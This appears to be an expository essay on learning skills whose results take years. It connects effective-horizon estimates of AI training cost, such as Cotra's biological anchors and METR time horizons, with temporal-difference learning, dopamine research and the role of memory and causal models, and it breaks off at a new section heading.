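# How people learn skills whose results take years, and what this implies for training artificial learners

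## Skills whose results take years, and the feedback available while learning them

The final results of some skilled work appear only years after the decisions that shaped them. A scientist commits to a research problem, or a company to a new product, long before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. People in such jobs finish few projects in a working life, yet some become good at choosing. How they do so is a question for psychologists and neuroscientists, and it also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because the cost of training a machine for such work depends on how soon the machine can get feedback on whether it is improving.

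### What final results alone can teach

A thirty-year career has room for six five-year projects, one after another. Suppose a person could run them by either of two methods, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 35% of the time. The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of projects, n, that the comparison needs with each method:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.35 − 0.30)² = 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

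The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% (the power). The middle term measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the methods, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many projects. The two methods together need about 2,740 projects, which would fill more than 450 careers.

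Choosing whichever method has worked better so far, without waiting for scientific proof, hardly helps a learner when the difference between methods is small. Someone who tries each method three times and keeps the one with more successes, tossing a coin after a tie, ends up with the better method about 55% of the time. Bigger differences are easier to see, but even doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% would take about 40 projects with each method to demonstrate by a scientist's standard. Colleagues can pool their results, and a finished project usually teaches more than whether it succeeded. But a person who knows only which of their own projects succeeded cannot learn a skill made up of many small improvements from that information.

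### Feedback that arrives before the result

A first-year doctoral student choosing a research problem will find out in about five years whether her dissertation produced worthwhile results. This is outcome feedback, information from the final result of a task, and she will get it only once.

Long before then she gets intermediate feedback, which is information she receives before the final result about the quality of her work. For example, a pilot experiment fails, or her supervisor points out that another laboratory tried the same thing. Intermediate feedback that she produces by evaluating her own work is called self-generated feedback, as when she rereads her proposal and notices that no possible finding would change anyone's mind.

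To make use of any of this she needs a value estimate, a learned expectation of how well things will turn out from the present situation. Hers might be that this problem, in this laboratory, has one chance in three of becoming a good dissertation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, gives the idea an exact form. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard version. The return from time t is the sum of all later rewards R, each one shrunk according to its distance:

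G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the average return expected from taking it and then following the same policy, or rule for choosing actions. When the pilot fails, the student's estimate might drop from one in three to one in five. The difference between what she expected and what she now observes or expects is a prediction error, and she gets it that afternoon, years before the outcome.

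A doctoral student whose dissertation fails still has to work out why. She may have chosen a poor research problem, or she may have lost a year to unreliable equipment. This is a case of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023) treat it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They say this is hard because effects come late, different sequences of actions can lead to the same situation, and many actions have no influence on the outcome. The student faces all three difficulties and has only one dissertation to learn from.

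She will also rely on proxy milestones, which are early, observable events that stand in for a distant result, such as a first accepted paper. To learn whether she can trust these milestones, and her own hunches, she needs calibration, which means checking a value estimate against final results and correcting it. In a kind learning environment, where feedback is prompt and accurate, calibration happens almost automatically. Choosing research problems is closer to a wicked environment, where feedback is late, missing or misleading.

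### Nominal and effective horizon

The nominal horizon is the time from an action to the final result by which the action should be judged. For the student's choice of problem, it is about five years. The effective horizon is how much experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to itself made it better or worse.

The second idea, effective horizon length, comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reproduces her definition in full. Effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear, to a chosen degree of certainty, whether "a perturbation to the model" (a small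 change) has helped or harmed its performance. For the student, the perturbation could be a new habit, such as always running a pilot before committing to a problem.

Cotra measures the length of the effective horizon in subjective seconds. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes one subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time has had about 1,000 subjective seconds of experience. The unit measures the amount of experience regardless of the machine's speed. Epoch AI suggests that for a model learning to mark single sentences true or false, the effective horizon might be no longer than the sentence.

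Luck can make the effective horizon much longer than the task. In the career example, the nominal horizon is five years, but telling the 35% method from the 30% one by final results takes 2,740 projects, or 13,700 years of experience. Cotra's definition also allows for other causes of delay: rare true results, noisy or biased stand-ins for them, slow consequences, and the cases that matter most seldom coming up.

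Early signals reduce the time needed, and even a poor one helps. Suppose a pilot study takes three months and works in 80% of the projects that will eventually succeed and in 20% of those that will fail, whichever method the student used. The difference between the methods shrinks from five points to three in the pilot results, so the same formula now gives about 4,160 pilots with each method, three times as many trials as before. But each trial takes a twentieth of the time, so the total drops from 13,700 years to about 2,080.

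That is still impractical for one person. A good value estimate makes the comparison much easier, because the student can compare problems' chances of success instead of their results, which also depend on luck over each five-year project. Suppose she can sketch and appraise one candidate problem a week. Her appraisals average 30% for problems found by one method and 35% for problems found by the other, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points within each method. She then needs about 63 appraisals per method to tell the two apart, which takes less than two and a half years in total.

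A researcher can learn from her own appraisals only if they are right on average. If they favour fashionable problems, making more of them will only make her more confident in the wrong method, and she can't detect the bias without the final results, which she doesn't have yet.

### From the effective horizon to the cost of training

Cotra introduced the quantity because she needed it for a formula:

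training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per effective horizon × number of effective horizons needed

In symbols, this is F × H × K·P^α. F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and earlier training runs. Because α is about 0.8, a larger network needs more training examples, but their number grows somewhat more slowly than the network's size.

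One of her own examples shows the sizes involved. She asks what it would take to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, and assumes an effective horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ operations per second and at least 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700, the product is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. (Her printed line has 10¹¹ in the place of the parameter count, but the total she gives matches 3 billion.)

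The computation needed for training is proportional to the horizon length, H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. H was also the number Cotra knew least about. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. The analogy to evolution supported a longer horizon, and human feedback supported a shorter one. According to Epoch AI, her short horizons run up to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), medium ones up to a million (12 days) and long ones up to a billion (32 years). Her central estimates for the computation range from about 10³² operations for the short band to about 10³⁷ for the long one.

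In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested, in a narrow setting, whether the training needed is proportional to the horizon. Their program labelled handwritten digits and got a reward immediately for every correct label. The researchers then made the learning algorithm spread the credit for each reward over earlier actions as well, across spans of 1 to 256 steps. The earlier actions had nothing to do with the reward, so a longer span added only noise. The number of digits the program needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed part plus a part proportional to the span, though the fit was worse for short spans and large models. Doubling the span therefore less than doubles the number of digits needed until the fixed part becomes negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.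 Their setting also left out rare and noisy rewards, which Cotra's quantity includes. I would conclude only that a longer wait, taken by itself, increases the training needed somewhat less than proportionally.

Nobody has measured the horizon length, H, for real occupations. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years. By this measure, the two horizons differ by a factor of up to 100 million. The researcher thinks this estimate is probably misleading, because a person learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback long before the company succeeds or fails.

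### Other meanings of "horizon"

Writers on machine learning use the word in several further senses, and the figures are not interchangeable.

"Long-horizon" often just means that a task is long. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* measures length by the number of steps an agent has to take, and finds that more steps bring more chances of error and make it harder to tell which decision led to success. But the length of a task can differ widely from the time it takes to learn the result. A student may choose a research problem in a month and wait five years to learn whether she chose well.

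In reinforcement learning, "horizon" usually refers to how far ahead the learner looks, which is set by the discount factor γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one branch of a fork yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². When γ is near 0, the gain of 50 barely counts, and when γ is near 1, the later loss nearly cancels it, so the branch looks attractive only at intermediate values of γ.

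Researchers convert γ into a number of steps in several ways. *POMRL* (2022) uses 1/(1 − γ) and calls it the "effective planning horizon". Hilton and colleagues choose γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for a horizon of h steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the total discount weight, and calls it the "effective horizon". For γ = 0.99, these methods give 100, 199 and (with a share of 5%) 299 steps. Cotra's quantity differs from all three because it depends on how noisy and how frequent the feedback is, as well as on how far ahead the learner looks. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for something else, an exponent in a bound on how many samples a learner needs.

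The best-known measure of horizon today is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and estimates the times for the rest. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. The time horizon also does not measure how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

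METR's figure describes what a model can do after training, while Cotra's describes how much experience each lesson takes during training, so a model could in principle handle month-long tasks after lessons that each lasted minutes. For long tasks, METR's measure also doesn't specify how much feedback the worker gets along the way. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), asks whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace someone who has a manager's usual guidance throughout a three-year project or someone who works entirely alone. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

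## Dopamine and learning from changes in expectation

Temporal-difference learning is a rule for using a prediction error, like the doctoral student's when her pilot failed, to learn about the step that led to it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the rule to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Neuroscientists have since used it to explain the activity of the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation.

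### The temporal-difference rule

The rule divides a task into situations and gives each one a value, V, which is the total reward the learner expects from there on. When the learner moves on to the next situation, the error is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one:

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(present)

The learner then moves the present value a fraction of the way towards what the step revealed. The learning rate, α, sets the fraction:

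new V(present) = V(present) + α·δ

In a simple example, a project has three stages, always succeeds, and brings a single reward of 1 at the end. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0. During the first project, moving from one stage to the next produces no error, because every stage has a value of 0. At the end the learner receives 1 where she expected 0, so the error is 1 and the last stage's value rises to 0.5.

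In the second project, her first error comes earlier. Moving from the middle stage, worth 0, to the last stage, now worth 0.5, gives an error of 0.5, and the middle stage's value rises to 0.25. The final reward of 1 then exceeds the expected 0.5, which raises the last stage's value to 0.75. In the third project, the first stage gains value too.

| | First stage | Middle stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
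| After project 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After project 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After project 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Value moves back one stage per project. After six projects, a whole career if each takes five years, the first stage's value is only about 0.66, although its true value is 1. With ten stages, six successes would leave the first four at 0.

A learner whose values are already accurate can learn from every step of every project, including projects she never finishes. Suppose she knows that projects like hers are worth 0.5 at the middle stage, and a new way of planning brings her to a position she recognises as worth 0.7. The error is +0.2, and she can credit the new way of planning at once. But she had to get those values from the results of finished projects or from someone whose values were already good.

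Without discounting, the errors within a project sum to the final reward minus the value at the start, because the value of each later stage is added once and subtracted once. In the third project, the errors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1. If the learner overrates the middle stage by 0.2, she gets 0.2 too much credit for reaching it and 0.2 too much blame on leaving it. The first stage keeps the excess credit until finished projects have lowered the middle stage's value.

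Real projects also involve luck. If one project in three succeeded at random, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the last stage's value would fluctuate around 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.27. A rate of 0.1 reduces that to about 0.11, but the learner then needs about seven projects to move halfway to a new true value. Other versions of the method move value to earlier stages faster, by applying each error to several earlier stages or by updating every stage from the final result, but a single lucky or unlucky result then affects every stage they update.

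### Recordings from dopamine neurons

The main evidence that brains use something like this rule began with recordings of single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with the rule. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

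When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons fired less than normal at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The burst returned when the juice arrived half a second early or late. So the neurons fired more when the outcome was better than expected and less when it was worse, and the expectation included when the reward would come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

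The rule accounts for each of these observations. A light that comes on unpredictably raises the expected reward, and that rise is a positive error. Juice that the light has fully predicted gives an error of 0, and missing juice gives a negative error. Schultz and colleagues point out that without this kind of error, an animal would have to wait for all its future rewards before it could assess a prediction, and remember in the meantime which parts of the prediction to change. In a later experiment, monkeys did a task of several steps in which the expected sum of future rewards rose and fell. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the dopamine responses closely followed the temporal-difference error at each step.

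The rule also predicts that the dopamine response will move gradually from the reward back to the cue, as the error in the worked example moves back one stage at a time from the end of the project. This prediction took much longer to confirm. Experiments had shown the response fading at the reward and growing at the cue, but no response in between. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, found the gradual shift in mice, both in the activity of the dopamine cells and in the dopamine they released.

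*A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, an earlier version of the work by Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), reports the speed of the shift. Mice that had never been in an experiment learned that an odour meant water was coming, and the researchers lengthened the delay between the two to make any shift in the dopamine response easier to see. The peak of the response moved earlier in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. At that pace, it would take about 250 trials to move by one second. The shift was faster in well-trained mice learning a new meaning for a familiar odour.

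The gradual shift doesn't settle whether dopamine follows the rule, because some versions of temporal-difference learning produce one and others don't. For the same reason, earlier failures to find the shift had not refuted the theory. Other timing results fit the rule less well. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reported that in mice, the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to grow and lagged far behind the animals' behaviour. In simple versions of the rule, a single system controls both responses, so they should change together.

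### Stimulating the neurons

Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning, because the neurons might merely reflect learning elsewhere. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the method that made a direct test possible. Researchers use a virus to make dopamine neurons in genetically modified rodents sensitive to light, so they can switch the neurons on or off with split-second timing to imitate a positive or negative error.

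Steinberg and colleagues used this method in 2013 to test an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. It already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from. If dopamine carries the error, artificially triggering a burst of dopamine when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the sound, and it did. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review, lists this "unblocking" among the effects of stimulation. It also reports that stimulation can keep an animal responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. In monkeys, dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to a picture followed by juice and stimulation than to one followed by juice alone, and the monkeys came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation within 20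 to 25 repetitions.

The brain also has to work out which action led to a burst of dopamine. In *Dynamic refinement of behavioral structure mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (2022), animals received dopamine stimulation whenever they made one particular spontaneous movement. At first, this also reinforced similar movements and movements made a few seconds earlier. With repeated pairings, the animals narrowed their behaviour to the movement that triggered the stimulation.

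Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced the reward with stimulation of dopamine fibres to test whether the wiring between dopamine neurons and their targets performs the steps of the calculation. They concluded that it does. But a dopamine burst can teach an animal something without adding value to a cue. In the three rat experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, the cues that came before the stimulation did not become valuable in themselves, but the rats still learned which event followed which, even when neither event was a reward. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the rule, in which the error only changes values.

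### Drugs and brain imaging in people

Researchers can rarely record from dopamine neurons in healthy people, so they give volunteers drugs that act on dopamine and measure blood oxygen in the brain with functional MRI. The best-known such experiment is by Pessiglione and colleagues (2006). Volunteers chose between symbols to win money in some trials and to avoid losing it in others. Some had taken 100 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and others 1 mg of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease*, a review, reports that people on levodopa chose the better-paying symbol more often than people on haloperidol. The levodopa group also had a larger prediction-error signal in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*,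 the effects appeared only when people were trying to win money.

That result has not held up well. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out that each group had only 13 people, and that the signal was larger under levodopa than under haloperidol but not than under a placebo. The same researchers found that levodopa weakened the brain's response to better-than-expected results in a social learning task. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* repeated the original task with 150 mg of levodopa and 2 mg of haloperidol, and found no credible evidence that levodopa improved learning or that either drug changed the error signal. Both drugs seemed instead to lower the amount of evidence people needed before choosing. This was not an exact repeat, because the doses differed from those used in 2006, and the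 larger dose of haloperidol may have raised dopamine in the striatum instead of blocking its effects. Still, the evidence that dopamine teaches by prediction error comes mainly from animals.

### Looking back from the reward

Some neuroscientists think animals learn by looking back from rewards, not by predicting forward from cues as the standard account holds. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that an important event, such as a reward, prompts an animal to search its memory for what came before. They argue that this is less demanding than predicting forward from every sight and sound, because rewards are much rarer and looking back requires only a memory of recent events. They propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

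The animal first learns how often the cue came before the reward. Bayes' rule then converts this into how often the reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) ÷ p(cue)

Suppose a researcher remembers that 60% of her laboratory's successful projects began with a pilot study. If 20% of all its projects succeed and 30% begin with a pilot, the chance of success after a pilot is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 40%, which is twice the laboratory's average. She can calculate this from the successes and the two overall rates, without tracking the outcome of each pilot.

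The researchers designed eleven tests on which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in mice with a light-emitting sensor. In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sugar water in the laboratory got drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals surprise, the response should have been largest at the start, when the mice didn't expect the drops. Instead, it grew with experience in every mouse. The mice drank eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed to learn that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas the prediction-error theory predicts a larger response when a reward comes sooner than expected.

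In other tests, mice heard a sound and received sugar water three seconds later. The dopamine response to the sound appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, although the standard theory predicts that the two rise together. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon licked later. Discounting should have made the dopamine response to the sound smaller, but it hardly changed. When the sugar water stopped coming, the mice stopped licking, but their dopamine still responded to the sound. In another test, the sound sometimes came a second time before the first reward arrived. The standard models predict a negative response to the second sound because it restarts the wait, but the response was positive.

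These results count against the versions of temporal-difference learning that the researchers tested. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) responded to them with a different version in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour, and the water came 75% of the time. Some of the mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a second odour.

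Unannounced water reduced both the mice's licking and their dopamine response to the first odour. Announced water left the licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less. A learner that looked only backwards from each reward should have lost confidence in the first odour equally in both groups, because in both it now came before only half of the rewards. Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if waiting between trials also has a value. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the first odour improves the mouse's prospects by less. Waiting without any odour is less valuable when a new odour announces the extra water.

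The weakness of this defence is that the result depends on how the theorist describes the time between trials. A version that tracked the exact time since the last trial wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that artificial neural networks trained with temporal-difference learning develop a description like the one that worked best, without being given it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective theory by arguing that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly equivalent. Every reward in the announced group would then still follow a familiar kind of odour, which would protect what the mouse has learned. Each theory can therefore explain the other side's best experiment by adding one assumption about how the animal divides up its experience.

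For slow skills, the two theories differ in how many finished projects a learner needs. In the three-stage example, a learner who looks back can connect the first stage with success after the first project, without waiting for value to travel back through the stages. But everything else she did in those five years also came before the success, so she needs more results, including failures, to find out what mattered. In both theories, learning begins with a reward that has already arrived.

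### How the time between rewards affects learning

If an animal learns by looking back from each reward to what preceded it, the time between rewards should affect how much it learns from each one. The reasoning comes from Bayes' rule, whose terms can be meaningfully combined only if they cover the same period of past experience. An animal rewarded a tenth as often has a tenth as many chances to update its memory of what precedes rewards, so each update has to be ten times as large.

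*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tested this in mice. The mice heard a quarter-second tone and, after a short delay that was always the same, received a drop of sugar water. Only the time from one trial to the next differed between groups. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

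| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

When trials were spaced 30 seconds to 10 minutes apart, the number of trials hardly affected how long the mice took to learn. Leaving out nine trials in ten did not slow their learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern and appeared before the licking did.

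Several control groups rule out simpler explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice that got fifty. Keeping them in the apparatus for most of an hour afterwards didn't help. Extra tones that meant nothing did not slow learning in the ten-minute group, and extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only a little. When only half of the tones brought sugar, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones, the mice needed 45 rewards instead of 94, which supports the idea that the interval between rewards sets the pace of learning. The researchers also fitted several models to the results, and only the retrospective one reproduced the pattern without an added assumption. Temporal-difference learning came fairly close once they scaled its learning rate by the interval between rewards, but the theory gives no reason for that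 scaling. The retrospective model's inventors ran this comparison, so a test by another laboratory would carry more weight.

The finding bears on the effective horizon because it shows that a learner with fewer results can learn more from each. There are good reasons not to extend the rule to people and to years, where it would mean that someone who sees a result every five years could learn far more from it than someone who sees one every week. The rule had already failed when rewards came an hour apart, where it predicted 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6. The delay between the tone and the sugar, which corresponds to the nominal horizon, was about a second in every group. The mice also only had to learn that a tone predicted sugar, either reliably or half the time. Chance makes it hard to tell a 35% method from a 30% method, and a larger update after each result doesn't change that. Burke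 and colleagues suggest that practised skills need repetition for other reasons, such as the difficulty of telling similar sounds or movements apart.

### Neurons with different time scales

A brain with only one discount factor, γ, would have trouble learning over both short and long time scales. A γ suited to singing a song would give almost no weight to tomorrow's meal. In 2025, Masset and colleagues and, separately, Sousa and colleagues reported dopamine neurons with different time scales, as though each had its own γ.

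In an earlier theoretical paper, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), Kurth-Nelson and Redish modelled a learner as a collection of small learners, each with its own discount factor. Together, these small learners produce a pattern seen in human and animal choices, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

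A learner that uses several discount factors can also work out when a reward will come. With a γ of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 1 two steps away or a reward of 0.9 one step away. With a γ of 0.5, the first case has a value of 0.25 and the second 0.45, so the learner can distinguish them. A single value hides this difference between a large result later and a smaller one soon, which matters to someone planning a project.

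The time scale also varies between parts of the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. Signals in the ventral part reflected rewards further into the past and future, while those in the dorsolateral part had the shortest horizon. The researchers were interested in behaviours that range from under a second to hours, such as singing and hunting. No one has shown that any dopamine neuron's signal reflects rewards months in the future, and ordinary discounting makes it hard to see how one could. If a neuron's valuation halved every ten seconds, a reward ten minutes away would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value.

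### Seconds and years

The delays in these experiments lasted only seconds. In the monkey recordings, the juice came a second or two after the light. Burke and colleagues used a delay of a little over one second, and Jeong and colleagues used three seconds and then nine. In the stimulation experiment, credit went to movements made a few seconds earlier. Five years is about 17 million times as long as nine seconds. Rewards came an hour apart in the slowest mouse group, but that hour separated one trial from the next, and no mouse had to connect a tone with sugar that came an hour later.

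Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was "not yet clear how far into the future such predictions can be made", and none of the later experiments found the limit. The limit may not be a fixed number of seconds. In Jeong and colleagues' account, whether a delay is short or long depends on the time between rewards, which would explain why going from three seconds to nine changed so little. In simulations, their model learned over time scales that differed by a factor of a hundred. Increasing nine seconds by that factor gives fifteen minutes, and five years is more than a hundred thousand times longer than that.

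The experiments make it plausible that a student's brain registers a prediction error when her pilot study fails, and that this error changes how she works afterwards. They don't show how she came to connect the pilot with the success of a dissertation five years away. She can't have learned that connection by repeating the whole sequence hundreds of times, as the mice did with odour and water.

Rats may have a quicker way of learning such values. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), researchers tracked how dopamine reflected the value of each place as rats searched for rewards in a maze that kept changing. Some values spread step by step along the paths a rat had just run, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. Others changed throughout the maze, which suggests that the rat used an internal map to infer how the latest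 reward affected the value of places it hadn't just passed through. People planning a project can similarly reason from one part of it to another without living through each step first.

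## Bridging long delays with memory, causal models and subgoals

A burst of dopamine lasts a fraction of a second, but a dissertation can take five years, so a student whose dissertation fails needs another way to connect the failure to her early decisions. She can remember those decisions until the result arrives, reason about which one caused the failure, or set goals that she will reach within months so that she can judge her decisions sooner.

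### Remembering the decision

In *Feedback Timing Modulates Brain Systems for Learning in Humans*, Foerde and Shohamy (2011) had people learn by trial and error, with feedback about one second or about seven seconds after each choice. Some of them had Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine cells and so disrupts the striatum. These patients had difficulty learning from immediate feedback but not from delayed feedback. Brain scans of healthy volunteers showed activity in the striatum when feedback was immediate. When feedback was delayed, they showed activity in the hippocampus, which people need to form memories of particular events.

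People with amnesia show the opposite pattern. According to *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback*, patients with presumed damage to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue had trouble learning from delayed feedback but not from immediate feedback. The results from both groups together are stronger evidence than either alone, because if delayed feedback were simply easier to learn from, the amnesic patients would have found it easier too.

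In Foerde and Shohamy's study, people also had better memories later of the events for which feedback had come late. Foerde, Braun and Shohamy (2012) found that Parkinson's patients learned poorly from immediate feedback but had enhanced memory for the events themselves, possibly because the hippocampus was partly compensating.

Some kinds of learning do suffer from a delay of seconds. *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* reports that late feedback impairs the learning of categories through practice, but not through conscious memory. The exact timing is unsettled. The results of *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing* conflict with earlier findings on ageing, and the paper suggests that timing differences of half a second may explain why. *Action or Stimulus* adds that which brain system people use may also depend on whether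 they are learning about their own actions or about what they saw.

People can assign credit to a decision long afterwards if they remember making it. Suppose reviewers reject the student's main finding in her fifth year because her samples had degraded. She remembers choosing cheap storage in her first year and expecting it to be good enough. She can compare the result with that expectation and change how she chooses storage in future. Value doesn't have to pass back through the stages in between, so the length of the gap matters only because she might forget. But she must have stored the decision in memory, the result must remind her of it, and she must recall correctly what she expected at the time. A dated note in her laboratory book would help with all three.

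*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that people use detailed memories even in simple tasks. In the study, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best conventional model, which keeps a running value for each option, correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to (guessing would give 25%). A neural network with a flexible memory of past trials predicted 68.3%. Letting the conventional model use any rule to update its values raised its accuracy only to 60.8%, so its weakness was its memory and not its updating rule.

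Each round of that task took at most 15 minutes, and the delayed feedback in the hippocampus studies came only seconds later. None of these experiments followed a decision for years. The case that memory can bridge longer gaps rests on people remembering some events for decades. Even with a perfect memory, though, the student could blame any of hundreds of first-year decisions.

### Knowing why a project failed

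Suppose a project succeeds only if five things go right: the problem matters, the method works, the samples survive, the data are reliable and no rival publishes first. If each has an independent 80% chance, the project has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Someone who knows only that the project failed can't tell which of the five went wrong, since each has about a 30% chance of having done so.

If better storage raised the samples' chance of surviving from 80% to 90%, the project's chance of success would rise from 33% to 37%. Detecting this from final results would take about 2,120 projects with each kind of storage, by the formula for comparing success rates. Someone who can check whether the samples survived needs only 196 with each, because luck in the other four parts no longer affects the comparison.

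Even 196 projects would take several careers, but a person with a causal model needs far fewer. A causal model is a set of beliefs about what causes what, such as that warmth breaks down proteins. The student can get this belief from a textbook, find a record of a freezer failure, and conclude that the freezer ruined her samples. She then replaces the freezer and keeps the rest of her plan. She can test this change by storing samples at two temperatures for a week. If she is right that degraded samples make projects fail, she doesn't need another five-year project to find out whether the new freezer is an improvement.

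Reinforcement learning similarly distinguishes between model-free learning, which adjusts values directly from prediction errors, and model-based learning, which builds a model of what each action leads to and searches it for good plans. A model-based learner can learn even from events that bring no reward, because any unexpected event can correct the model. People seem to combine the two. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found signs of model-based planning in people's choices and in the striatal signals that researchers usually connect with model-free learning.

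But people can't mentally simulate a five-year project move by move. In *Learning to Move and Plan like the Knight*, Velázquez-Vargas and Taylor (2025) had students move a cursor across a grid using eight keys, each of which made a different knight's move from chess. In one experiment, 25 students had to reach targets between one and four moves away, and did worse on the more distant ones. Judging by the model that fitted their behaviour, they may have looked no more than three moves ahead. Velázquez-Vargas and Taylor suspect that working memory sets this limit, and that the limit may be why people break complex skills into parts. A planner that looks only three moves ahead needs a way to judge whether the position it would reach is a good one.

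### Learning the value of intermediate positions

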